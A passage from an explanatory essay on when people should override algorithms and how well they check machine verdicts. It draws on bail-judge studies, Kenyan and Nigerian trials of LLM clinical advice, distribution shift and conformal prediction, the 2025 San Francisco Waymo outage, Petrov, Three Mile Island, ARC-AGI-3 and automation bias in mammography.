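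Like Kleinberg and colleagues, the researchers used the records of more lenient judges to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. The answer depends heavily on this estimate. If they had instead assumed the best or the worst about every jailed defendant, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. But their main result held under several other estimation methods and several definitions of misconduct.

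One study found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random. On average, the overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

The successful and less successful judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, for similar defendants, and used the recorded facts similarly. They seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. The less successful judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. They also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for serious violence while on release. In a survey, they placed far more importance on demographic factors such as race, while the successful judges cared more about mental health, drug use and financial resources.

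Extra information therefore helps some people and misleads others. Excluding everything a judge notices in the courtroom from a machine's inputs removes decisive facts like the broken leg, but it also removes a good deal of prejudice and irrelevant detail. A court would also have had difficulty identifying the successful judges in advance, because although they were less likely to have worked in law enforcement, their politics and years of experience were similar to those of the other judges.

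Most of the other field studies that Angelova and colleagues review are also unfavourable to overrides. Hiring managers who often overrode a test hired worse employees. When doctors departed from the guidelines for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, there was usually no measurable justification. But as patients, doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medicines less often than others do, perhaps because they know more about when the guidelines don't fit.

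These results may not carry over to the girl's clinic. A judge who has a suspicion about a defendant can do little to test it, whereas a health worker can count the girl's breaths again or keep her for an hour to see whether she drinks. An override that follows a second look should be right more often than one based on a first impression. The machines also differ, since the bail algorithm added up points for a short list of coded facts, while clinics have begun to use tools that read the whole note.

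### Three studies in clinics

The trial of AI Consult, the Kenyan tool with coloured flags, followed a larger study of the same tool. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, where about half of the clinicians could see the flags. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, paid for the study and helped write it.

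Independent physicians then read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In visits after a one-month adjustment period, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who could see the tool's flags. That is one diagnostic error avoided in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. The physicians often disagreed about whether a note contained an error (kappa was between 0.22 and 0.29), but since they didn't know who had the tool, this noise would tend to hide a difference between the groups rather than create one.

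The physicians' ratings are hard to interpret because they were based on clinicians' notes, and the tool also changed how clinicians wrote them. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. The largest fall in errors, 32%, was in history-taking and examination, where a reader has to rely on what the clinician wrote down. Clinicians may have asked their patients more questions, or may have recorded more of what they had always asked. When a language model, GPT-4.1, rated the notes in place of the physicians, its ratings showed a 22% fall in treatment errors. Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have come to write notes that a language model would rate more highly, since one had been checking their notes throughout the study.

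About a week after the visit, 3.8% of the patients whose clinicians had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients didn't answer.

The later trial by Agweyu and colleagues was designed to measure what happened to patients. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without the tool. Research assistants phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Treatment failures included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care and receiving an unsafe prescription. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool decided which events counted as failures.

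Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08. A ratio below 1 means lower odds of failure with the tool, even though the raw failure rate was slightly higher with it. This can happen because the two groups of patients came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients seen with the tool but only 9% of the others.

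The interval runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more. About 20 patients in 1,000 had a failure, so 13 fewer would be a very large benefit, and a modest benefit is also possible. The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily miss a smaller improvement. They also report that detecting modest differences in hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

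Reviewers of 2,000 records from the trial saw a much clearer difference. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for diagnoses and 1.71 times as high for treatment plans. But the trial found no clear improvement in the specific practices it checked, such as correct use of antibiotics or diagnosis of high blood pressure.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) covered 660 patient visits to two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. At each visit, a health worker examined the patient and wrote a plan, a language model commented on it, and the health worker revised it. A physician then examined the same patient independently and provided the actual treatment. Afterwards, the physician rated both versions of the health worker's plan without being told which was which.

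The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients in response to the advice, and after 95% of visits they said it had helped them provide better care. But the physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans and in about 63% of the revised ones. The share of plans that left out a needed medicine fell from 38% to about 36%, while useless tests rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients. Weak evidence suggested that the advice also removed a few of the most harmful plans. Hostility to AI doesn't seem to explain the physicians' ratings, because they tended to prefer whichever plan they *believed* the model had helped with.

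After reading the model's advice, the health workers dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative, which saved effort. But they also added 27 anaemia tests, of which only one was positive. About 11% of the adults in this part of the study were anaemic, so the advice was no better at finding anaemic patients than picking adults at random, although 27 tests are too few to be sure.

Three academic physicians also rated the plans for 59 of the patients. The researchers chose these cases because the on-site physicians considered the original plan very harmful or thought the revision had made a large difference. The academics, who never met the patients, found errors in 63% of the original plans and about 48% of the revised ones. The on-site physicians found errors in 93% of the same original plans and about 90% of the revised ones, and the difference between those two rates could be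 due to chance.

The health workers were poor at telling useful advice from bad, although their training had warned them that the model could be wrong. The model recommended almost four changes per patient. GPT-5, another language model, compared these recommendations with the on-site physician's plan. It judged that 53% brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's, 35% moved it further away, and the rest were unclear. According to the published counts, the health workers followed 37% of the recommendations that brought their plans closer and 34% of those that moved them further away.

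If the physician's plan counts as correct, these figures give a rough value of q. About 35% of the recommendations that the health workers rejected would have moved them away from the physician's plan, and they would have done equally well by rejecting advice at random.

### Who can tell whether a decision was good?

The results of the three studies follow a pattern:

| | According to people who read the notes | According to other evidence |
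|---|---|---|
| Kenya, first study | Fewer diagnostic and treatment errors | No significant difference in how patients felt |
| Kenya, randomised trial | Better diagnoses and treatment plans | No significant difference in treatment failures |
| Nigeria | Fewer errors in 59 selected cases | Little or no improvement according to physicians who examined the patients, and mixed laboratory results |

One explanation is that the tools improved the notes more than the care. Suppose the health worker never counts the girl's breaths and writes a clear, complete note about a child with a virus. Paracetamol and advice to come back are a sensible plan for the child in the note, so a physician or a language model reviewing it later will approve. They can check the plan against the note, but they can't tell whether the note describes the girl accurately.

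This also limits what we can learn from agreement between a machine and expert readers. In the first Kenyan study, the physicians found diagnostic errors in 46% of the visits that ended with a red flag for diagnosis, 35% of those that ended with a yellow one and 21% of those that ended with a green one. The flags were informative but far from reliable. But the physicians and the software had read the same notes, so their agreement doesn't show whether the notes contained errors.

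The same applies to judgments about overrides. In the randomised trial, expert reviewers judged 92% of 1,000 sampled red alerts to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed only about a fifth of these alerts, and the reviewers thought the clinicians' decision whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 72% of cases. Some of those clinicians were probably careless, but others may have had good reasons that they didn't write down and the reviewers couldn't know about, such as a patient being unable to afford the test.

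However, the on-site physicians are not necessarily the correct standard. Laboratory tests in Nigeria identified 49 adults with anaemia, but the physicians had planned an anaemia test for only 4 of them. Health workers who had read the model's advice requested the test for 5 of the 49.

Some of the disagreement in Nigeria may also be about values. Abaluck and colleagues suspect that it came mainly from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, whose treatment the academics valued more than the on-site physicians did. The academics may have understood the long-term danger better, or the on-site physicians, having talked to the patients, may have doubted that someone who came in with a sore knee would take blood-pressure tablets for years. Under the model's instructions, high blood pressure was a low priority unless there were signs of a severe heart condition, yet the sample reply printed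 in the paper begins with a patient's blood pressure. Somebody has to decide whether that reply is good care or a failure to follow the clinic's standard, because examining the patient can't answer that question.

Patients' own reports are an imperfect guide too. In the first Kenyan study, 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate medicines later sought care elsewhere, compared with 7.9% of those who received inappropriate ones. The second group may have been satisfied because they got the antibiotic they wanted.

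A clinician in the room can still miss what matters. The Kenyan software also checked the notes of clinicians who couldn't see its flags, and it stored the results. One of their patients, a young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse, died. The notes alone were enough to trigger several red alerts that called for a closer look at the heart and lungs.

The three studies therefore give good reason to distrust any evaluation of a machine in which the evaluators saw only the notes the machine was given. The Nigerian comparison is the most direct evidence for this, because both groups of physicians rated the same plans, but it covers just 59 unusual cases. The studies don't show that a person who has met the patient always judges better. They also used models from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger models have since been released, so newer tools might give better advice from the same notes.

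### What a language model can and cannot read

A defender of machines can reply that the broken-leg argument was made against formulas with only a few inputs. The pneumonia model used 46 facts about each patient and could not take in written remarks. A language model can read that the girl's mother says she "isn't herself" and that the family lives a day's walk away. If somebody types "broke his leg this morning", a language model is unlikely to predict that he will go to the cinema.

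Before AI Consult, the Kenyan clinics used a system of fixed decision trees. According to Korom and colleagues, that system and other improvements at the clinics raised compliance with guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year. But the decision trees covered only some common conditions. AI Consult is a real advance because its language model could comment on almost any visit.

A machine can use only what somebody has recorded. Suppose 100 children have identical notes that mention a fever, a runny nose and a fast pulse. Ten are limp and drowsy, which nobody wrote down, and their risk of serious illness is 20%. The other 90 have almost no risk. The best possible estimate from the notes is 2% for every child, so a machine that refers children only if their risk is above 5% sends all 100 home, including two who are seriously ill. Someone who sees the children can refer the ten drowsy ones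 and catch both. A more intelligent model couldn't do this from the notes, because the notes are identical.

During the first Kenyan study, staff and patients' complaints led to 12 safety reports. In three of them, the software could not have helped, because nobody had entered the necessary detail or the patient had left before treatment was complete.

Recording the relevant facts doesn't always make a difference either. One Kenyan clinician complained of getting red flags for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep tablets down. To test how much of the problem came from missing information, Abaluck and colleagues kept the health workers' plans, replaced their observations with those of the on-site physicians, and ran the model again. Its laboratory test recommendations moved closer to the physicians' choices, but its medicine recommendations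 did not clearly improve. The model still suggested more than one change per patient that would have moved the plan away from the physician's. Either the physicians' notes were incomplete too, or the model drew different conclusions from the same facts.

A machine can also prompt clinicians for missing information, which no formula in Meehl's day could do. AI Consult showed a red flag if a clinician hadn't recorded vital signs such as temperature and pulse. For the 100 children with identical notes, a single question about drowsiness would identify the ten. Such prompts may be the most useful way for a language model to recover missing context, and they might account for part of the large fall in history-taking errors.

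Questions take time, though. In the first Kenyan study, the median visit lasted about 16 minutes with the tool and 13 without it, but in the later trial it was 11 minutes in both groups. The clinics also had to make the tool more lenient about gaps in the patient's history, because early versions raised too many red flags. A machine's questions can cover only the possibilities it generates, while a person in the room may notice something that nobody thought to ask about.

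Clinicians could also record more of their impressions. Before seeing the flag, the health worker could rate, from 0 to 10, how worried she is about the girl. A clinician's unease helps predict serious infection, so the rating might be a valuable input. But Angelova and colleagues' results give reason to test such impressions before trusting them, because a similar rating by judges might mostly have recorded their reactions to race and to the last violent case they heard. The clinic would have to check whether the ratings improve on predictions made from the rest of the note, and whether some health workers' ratings do so more than others'. Serious illness is so rare that a network of clinics would have to pool its records to find out.

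## Situations unlike the training data

A health worker can record everything about a child and the machine can still go wrong, because the case is unlike any it learned from. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it now meets. In symbols, the training cases follow a joint probability

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x),

where x stands for the inputs and y for the outcome, and either factor can change.

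If P(x) changes, the model receives new kinds of input. Suppose developers fitted the clinic's model to data from children aged one to five, and a mother brings in a three-week-old baby with a fever. The model doubles its estimate of the odds of illness for any child under three years old, including this baby. But fever is far more dangerous at three weeks than at two years, and the training data included no newborns, so the model could not learn this.

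If P(y | x) changes, the same inputs no longer predict the same outcomes. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital had to switch off Epic's sepsis alert because it was raising so many false alarms. Finlayson and colleagues explain in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that Covid had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

Some events have no precedent in the data. In 2022, contaminated cough syrup killed dozens of children in the Gambia by destroying their kidneys. A model that predicts serious infection has no category for a feverish child whose medicine is poisoning her. Doctors had never seen this at their hospitals either and took weeks to find the cause.

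### Confident and wrong

One might hope that a model would at least become less sure of itself in unfamiliar territory. Often it becomes more sure. Suppose a model learned from children with pulses between 80 and 160 that the odds of serious illness are 0.002 at a pulse of 100, and that every 10 extra beats multiply them by 1.5. (These numbers are invented.) At a pulse of 150, the odds are

0.002 × 1.5⁵ = 0.015,

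or a risk of about 1.5%. Then a faulty sensor reports a pulse of 400. The formula multiplies by 1.5 thirty times and gives odds of about 380 to 1, so the model is 99.7% certain that the child is seriously ill. If the sensor falls off and reports 0, the estimated risk is about 0.003%. A child whose heart had stopped would get the same score, which makes her the safest patient in the clinic.

The training data covered only values between 80 and 160, so at 0 or 400 the formula extends the trend from that range. Neural networks are more flexible, but many also extend trends this way, and their confidence can approach 100% as the inputs move further from the training data.

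A model that chooses between categories has to divide 100% among them, even if none of them is right. If its only options are a virus, pneumonia and an ear infection, it may give a child with meningitis 95% for "virus", which means only that a virus fits better than the other two.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The simplest detector uses the model's confidence and sets aside any case in which the most likely answer has a probability below, say, 80%. This catches many borderline cases, but it would miss the child with a pulse of 400.

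Other detectors ignore the model's answer and measure how far the inputs are from the training cases. Let t and p be a child's temperature and pulse, measured in standard deviations from the average, and let r be the correlation between them. A common measure, the Mahalanobis distance, is given by

d² = (t² − 2rtp + p²) / (1 − r²).

Feverish children usually have fast pulses, so suppose r is 0.6. A child who is 2 standard deviations above average on both has a d² of 5. A child with the same fever but a pulse 2 standard deviations below average has a d² of 20. If the readings followed a bell-shaped distribution, about 1 child in 12 would be at least as unusual as the first, and about 1 in 22,000 would be at least as unusual as the second. Each of the second child's readings is fairly ordinary alone, but the combination is very unusual, and doctors associate it with typhoid, among other things.

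For images and text, developers usually measure how far a neural network's internal representation of a new case is from its representations of the training cases, because raw pixels and words are hard to compare. They can also train several models on different samples of the data and treat disagreement between them as a sign that the case is unfamiliar.

Methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs work much better on very strange inputs than on slightly strange ones. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested detectors on a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 kinds of object. One of the stronger methods had an AUC of about 0.96 on unfamiliar images of things like textures and plants, but only about 0.78 on images of objects similar to the familiar ones. Slightly strange cases are probably the greater danger in a clinic, because people can easily recognize an extreme value,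 such as a pulse of 400, as an error.

Base rates matter here too, because when unfamiliar cases are rare, most of a detector's flags can be false alarms. Suppose 1 case in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 90% of those but flags 5% of ordinary cases. Fewer than 2% of its flags will be right, and staff may start ignoring them.

Detectors of this kind check only the inputs, so they cannot detect a change in how inputs relate to outcomes. For example, a child with Covid may have the same temperature and pulse as an earlier child with sepsis. To find such a change, somebody has to compare the model's predictions with what happens afterwards. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) recommends doing this continually for digital twins, which are computer models that receive live data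 from a physical system and guide decisions about it. Machinery wears out and conditions change, so a model that was accurate at first may not stay accurate.

This is easier when outcomes are known quickly. An engineer may know within seconds whether a model predicted a turbine's temperature correctly, but the girl's clinic sees only about three serious illnesses a year. Six next year could mean that the true rate had doubled, but the clinic would see six or more about one year in twelve even if the rate hadn't changed.

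### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction takes a different approach. It turns a model's output into a set of possible answers, and makes the set large enough to contain the true answer with a chosen probability. The usual version works like this:

1. The developers choose an acceptable error rate α, say 10%, and set aside some past cases that they did not use to fit the model. Suppose they have 99 of these calibration cases.
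2. For each one, they calculate a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. A high score means the truth surprised the model.
3. They sort the scores and take number (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90, counting from the smallest. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new child, they list every diagnosis whose score would be 0.85 or less, which means every diagnosis to which the model gives at least 15%.

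If the model gives the feverish girl 75% for a virus, 18% for pneumonia and 7% for an ear infection, her set is {virus, pneumonia}. The promise is

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

where Y is the true diagnosis and C(X) is the set. The proof is short. If the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that the order in which the cases arrived carries no information, then its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 possible places among the others. There is therefore at least a 90% chance that it is among the 90 smallest.

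This guarantee holds even if the model is poor. A poor model produces larger sets. But the guarantee is weaker than it sounds, for two reasons.

One limitation is that the guarantee applies to the average over all patients. Suppose the only answers are "seriously ill" and "not seriously ill". Serious illness is so rare that a set containing only "not seriously ill" for every child would easily meet a 90% guarantee while missing every seriously ill child.

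Developers can fix this by calibrating separately on the seriously ill children, if they have enough of them. To guarantee catching 95%, the method uses the score at position (n + 1) × 0.95, rounded up. Clark and colleagues' records include only 16 seriously ill children, which gives position 17. Since there is no 17th score, the method can meet the guarantee only by listing "seriously ill" for every child. It needs at least 19 past cases of serious illness to do anything more useful.

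The other reason is that the new cases have to be exchangeable with the old ones, which is exactly what fails under distribution shift. Suppose a new infection arrives and accounts for 30% of the clinic's patients. If the sets still contain the truth for 90% of the other patients but for only half of these, overall coverage falls to

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 78%.

The sets of possible diagnoses for the new infection may also be small. If the model is confident in a wrong diagnosis, the health worker sees only that diagnosis and has no reason to suspect an error.

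Statisticians have found partial remedies. When only the inputs have changed, developers can give more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new patients. If babies made up 3% of the old cases and make up 30% of the new ones, each baby in the old records counts ten times as much. This works only if signs still mean what they used to and the old records contain some babies.

Gibbs and Candès proposed a method in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) that works for any kind of shift. After each case, it updates the working error rate by

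α(next) = α(now) + γ × (α − error),

where "error" is 1 if the set missed the truth and 0 if it didn't. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.009, which makes later sets larger, and a success raises it by 0.001. Over a long run, the share of misses settles near 10% whatever happens to the patients. But the method has to learn the true answer after each case, and it adjusts only *after* it has made mistakes. That is fine for forecasting tomorrow's demand for electricity. It is much less reassuring if one mistake can destroy the power station.

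### The San Francisco power cut

A machine that recognises an unfamiliar situation can ask a person for help. Waymo's driverless taxis did this when a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes first ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. The power cut also caused a "concentrated spike" in requests, and the backlog left some cars waiting in the road.

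In a later filing to the California regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Lights began failing at about noon, but the company says its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal, and at about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service. The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, although not all were at dark lights. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself.

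The city described the evening differently. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars, compared with 6 the previous Saturday. An ambulance arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo blocked its way. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. A Waymo was also in the way when firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m., well before the surge in requests that Waymo describes. But the agency accepts that its records can't fully separate the harm done by the cars from that done by the power cut.

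The cars had encountered dark traffic lights before, but it was unusual for so many cars to encounter them at the same time. A system that examines only one car's surroundings would not detect this. The remote workers could handle requests that arrived more or less independently. If they can answer 20 requests a minute and 30 arrive, 300 cars will be waiting after half an hour, and the last one will wait 15 minutes. These numbers are hypothetical, as Waymo hasn't published the real ones.

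Stopping to wait for help is usually a cautious choice for one car, but hundreds of stationary cars can block an ambulance. Some of the taxis also blocked one another. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, staff may then have to move the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each one as independent.

Waymo has since added an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about dead traffic lights. It can also mark a whole region as blacked out so that cars there make fewer requests. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo told a hearing in March 2026 that it had also given its hotline staff more training and begun sorting problems by urgency. It declined to disclose how many remote workers it has per car or when it would have more capacity. In the spring, the regulator's staff asked Waymo about rider safety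 during operational disruptions, and Waymo supplied more information in May (CPUC, 2026).

The main technical change therefore lets the cars decide more often without a person. That seems sensible at intersections with dark traffic lights, which the cars were apparently crossing well. It may not help in an earthquake, when lights fail, roads crack and the phone network may fail too. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), the engineer Philip Koopman argues that regulators should demand some proof that the cars can handle an earthquake.

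### Petrov and the false missile warning

People who think humans should keep the final say often mention Stanislav Petrov. On the night of 26 September 1983, he was the duty officer at a Soviet bunker that received warnings from satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, and he was right. Sunlight on high clouds had apparently triggered the warnings.

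Petrov explained his reasons in later interviews, including with the Washington Post in 1999 and the BBC in 2013. He expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles. The satellite system was new, and he didn't fully trust it. Radar operators also told him they had seen no missiles. He was never certain, and he said his instructions had been to rely on the computer's readings.

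His argument about the five missiles can be written with Bayes' rule:

odds of an attack = odds before seeing the number × P(five missiles | attack) / P(five missiles | false alarm).

Suppose 1 warning in 1,000 is real, 1% of real attacks would look as small as the one Petrov saw, and half of false alarms would. The odds of an attack are then about 0.001 × 0.01 / 0.5, or 1 in 50,000. A computer could have done this calculation, but nobody had given it the facts about American strategy that Petrov knew.

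Petrov may also have been lucky. Soviet leaders in 1983 worried about a small surprise attack on their commanders, which might have begun with very few missiles. In that case, the same reasoning would have led to disaster. The outcome alone doesn't show that he decided well, though his reasons seem good.

Even if he decided very well, one case is weak evidence about how other officers would decide. His success is only 1.8 times as likely if 90% of officers would have done as he did as it is if 50% would have (0.9 / 0.5). The evidence is weaker still because an officer who passed on a false warning that his superiors then dismissed would probably not have become famous, and nobody knows how many such officers there have been. Russian officials have also said that one man's report could not have started a war, because the country would have needed confirmation from several sources before launching.

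### Three Mile Island

At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, people overrode a machine's correct response. The main account is the October 1979 report of the investigating commission, which President Carter appointed and John Kemeny chaired.

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened to reduce it, and the reactor shut itself down. The valve should have closed a few seconds later, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light on the control panel showed only whether the valve was receiving the electric power that held it open. When the light went out, the operators thought the valve had closed.

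After about two minutes the pressure had fallen so low that two emergency pumps automatically began pushing about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor. The operators then saw that the water level was rising in the pressuriser, a tank that is supposed to contain some steam to regulate the pressure. They had learned never to let this tank fill completely, and they concluded that the reactor had too much water. Within a few minutes they shut off one emergency pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

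The water level in the tank was rising because water was escaping through the valve at the top and steam was forming elsewhere in the reactor. Nearly half the core eventually melted. The commission concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators or their supervisors had left the emergency cooling on.

The operators had faced something like distribution shift. They had trained on a simulator that could not show the water level rising while the pressure fell. In everything they had practised, a high level meant plenty of water, so they acted on that experience. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, which probably made it harder to think.

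The emergency pumps did better because their rule was simple. They started whenever the pressure was low, so nobody needed to identify the stuck valve first. Engineers can write rules like this when they know one variable that matters in nearly every emergency, as they do for a reactor, whose core has to stay covered in water. It is hard to think of such a variable for a feverish child. Someone also had to foresee that a reactor might lose water, though not necessarily in this particular way.

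The accident at Three Mile Island was less novel than it seemed to the operators. In September 1977, a valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, and the operators there had made the same mistake about the water level. That reactor was running at low power, so little harm followed. An engineer at the company that built both reactors warned his colleagues, but the warning never reached the Three Mile Island operators.

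### Do only people handle novelty?

Someone who accepts all this could still defend human judgement, though much less convincingly than at the beginning of 2026, by arguing that people are at least able to cope with something completely new, whereas machines can only repeat patterns from their training.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple video games designed to test the claim. The player gets no instructions and has to work out by experiment what the controls do, what the rules are and how to win. People can solve all the games without special knowledge. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* first reported the best score by a leading model as 0.37%. The foundation revised its figures in April, which raised the best score to 0.50%.

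Scores then rose quickly. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, up from a previous record of 7.8%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the standard harness, the software that presents the game to the model and returns its moves. The model used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels.

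The scores need some care, because they measure efficiency as well as success. For each level a model completes, it scores

(human moves / model's moves)²,

up to a maximum of 1, where the human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that needs 100 moves where this person needed 10 gets only 1% for the level. The scores below 1% in March therefore don't show that the models were failing 99% of the levels. A model that finished every level with 26% more moves than the human benchmark would score about 63%.

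The harness also affects scores a great deal. Astra scored 99.9% with a different one, which preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect for GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model. It scored 38.3% with these settings, against 7.8% in the official test, which discarded its reasoning after every move. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts such settings if they are available to everyone and weren't made for the test. So some of the apparent inability to handle novelty came from not remembering the last few moves.

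The individual games are new to the models, but the format was public before Anthropic built Opus 5, so the company could have trained the model on similar puzzles. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness, a private set of puzzle games. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than the older model on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. In an earlier experiment, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game with a harness built by hand for that game, but 0% on an unfamiliar one.

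These results don't establish the general claim that only people can handle novelty. Astra worked out games it had never seen, usually in fewer moves than people needed. The model had seen other games, but so had the people, so that would be an odd reason to call its success mere repetition.

But the ARC games leave out much of what makes an emergency difficult. Players can press a button just to see what happens, which a reactor operator can't do. Nothing changes in a game until the player moves, and thinking time doesn't affect the score, while a driverless car may have a second to react. The screen also shows the true state of the game, whereas at Three Mile Island a light on the panel misled the operators who relied on it. And players know from the start that the rules are unfamiliar. The operators didn't know that their situation was unfamiliar, and their worst mistake was to treat it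 as one they recognised.

The result is also weak evidence about other kinds of machine. Astra's success at puzzles doesn't show that a sepsis alarm would recognise a new disease. A clinic or power company needs results for the system it plans to use and for the people who would otherwise do the job.

A fairer comparison would use a simulator. Researchers could give operators and machines the same long run of routine work, then introduce a rare combination of faults without warning, including a sensor that gives wrong readings, and limit the time to act. They should count false alarms during the routine hours as well as disasters during the faults, because an evaluator that treats every odd reading as an emergency would do well during the faults but be useless during routine work. Neither the operators nor the machine's developers should have seen the faults before, which becomes harder to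 ensure each time somebody publishes the test.

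## How well people check a machine's verdicts

At Three Mile Island, the operators overrode a machine that was right. People can also make the opposite mistake and accept a verdict that is wrong. Hospitals and armies often answer worries about a machine by promising that a person will have the final say. In the girl's clinic, the software shows a green flag, and the health worker is supposed to notice if it should have been red. How much this protects the girl depends on how often people in the health worker's position catch such errors.

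### The ironies of automation

The classic argument that people won't catch many of a machine's errors comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants. Bainbridge observed that engineers automate a process partly because they think human operators are unreliable, then ask those same operators to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Watching and taking over both become harder once the machine does everything else.

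According to Bainbridge, even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour if hardly anything on it changes. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators write down the readings doesn't help much either, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

This problem is extreme at the clinic. It sees about three serious illnesses a year, so software that caught 90% of them would miss about one every three years. To catch that one mistake, the health worker would have to stay alert while seeing about 3,000 children.

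An operator who used to run the plant by hand may find it hard to take over after years of watching, because he is badly out of practice and the plant is behaving strangely. He also lacks a feel for what the plant has been doing. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on people who had learned on manual ones, and that the next generation would never have those skills.

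Bainbridge also saw a problem that practice can't solve. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can't be expected to know which of its decisions to reject. She called judging them "an impossible task".

That seems too strong, because checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. The Kenyan clinician who thought a baby had a cold hadn't suspected a heart problem, but once the software suggested one, she could listen to his heart herself. A green flag is harder to check because it doesn't direct the health worker to anything, so she would have to repeat the whole assessment.

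### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a category on the standard reporting scale, supposedly suggested by an AI system, and then chose their own. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

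| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare how radiologists did when the AI's suggestions were right with how they did when the suggestions were wrong. They don't measure how much worse radiologists did with AI than without it. Some of the gap may come from right suggestions helping, and the experiment can't separate that help from the harm done by wrong ones. Suggestions were also wrong far more often than one would expect from a system in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the answers.

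At these rates, inexperienced radiologists would rate about 62% of the 40 mammograms correctly (0.7 × 79.7 + 0.3 × 19.8), and very experienced ones about 71%. Someone who copied every suggestion would rate 70% correctly. Checking the suggestions therefore made the inexperienced radiologists' results worse and barely improved those of the very experienced radiologists.

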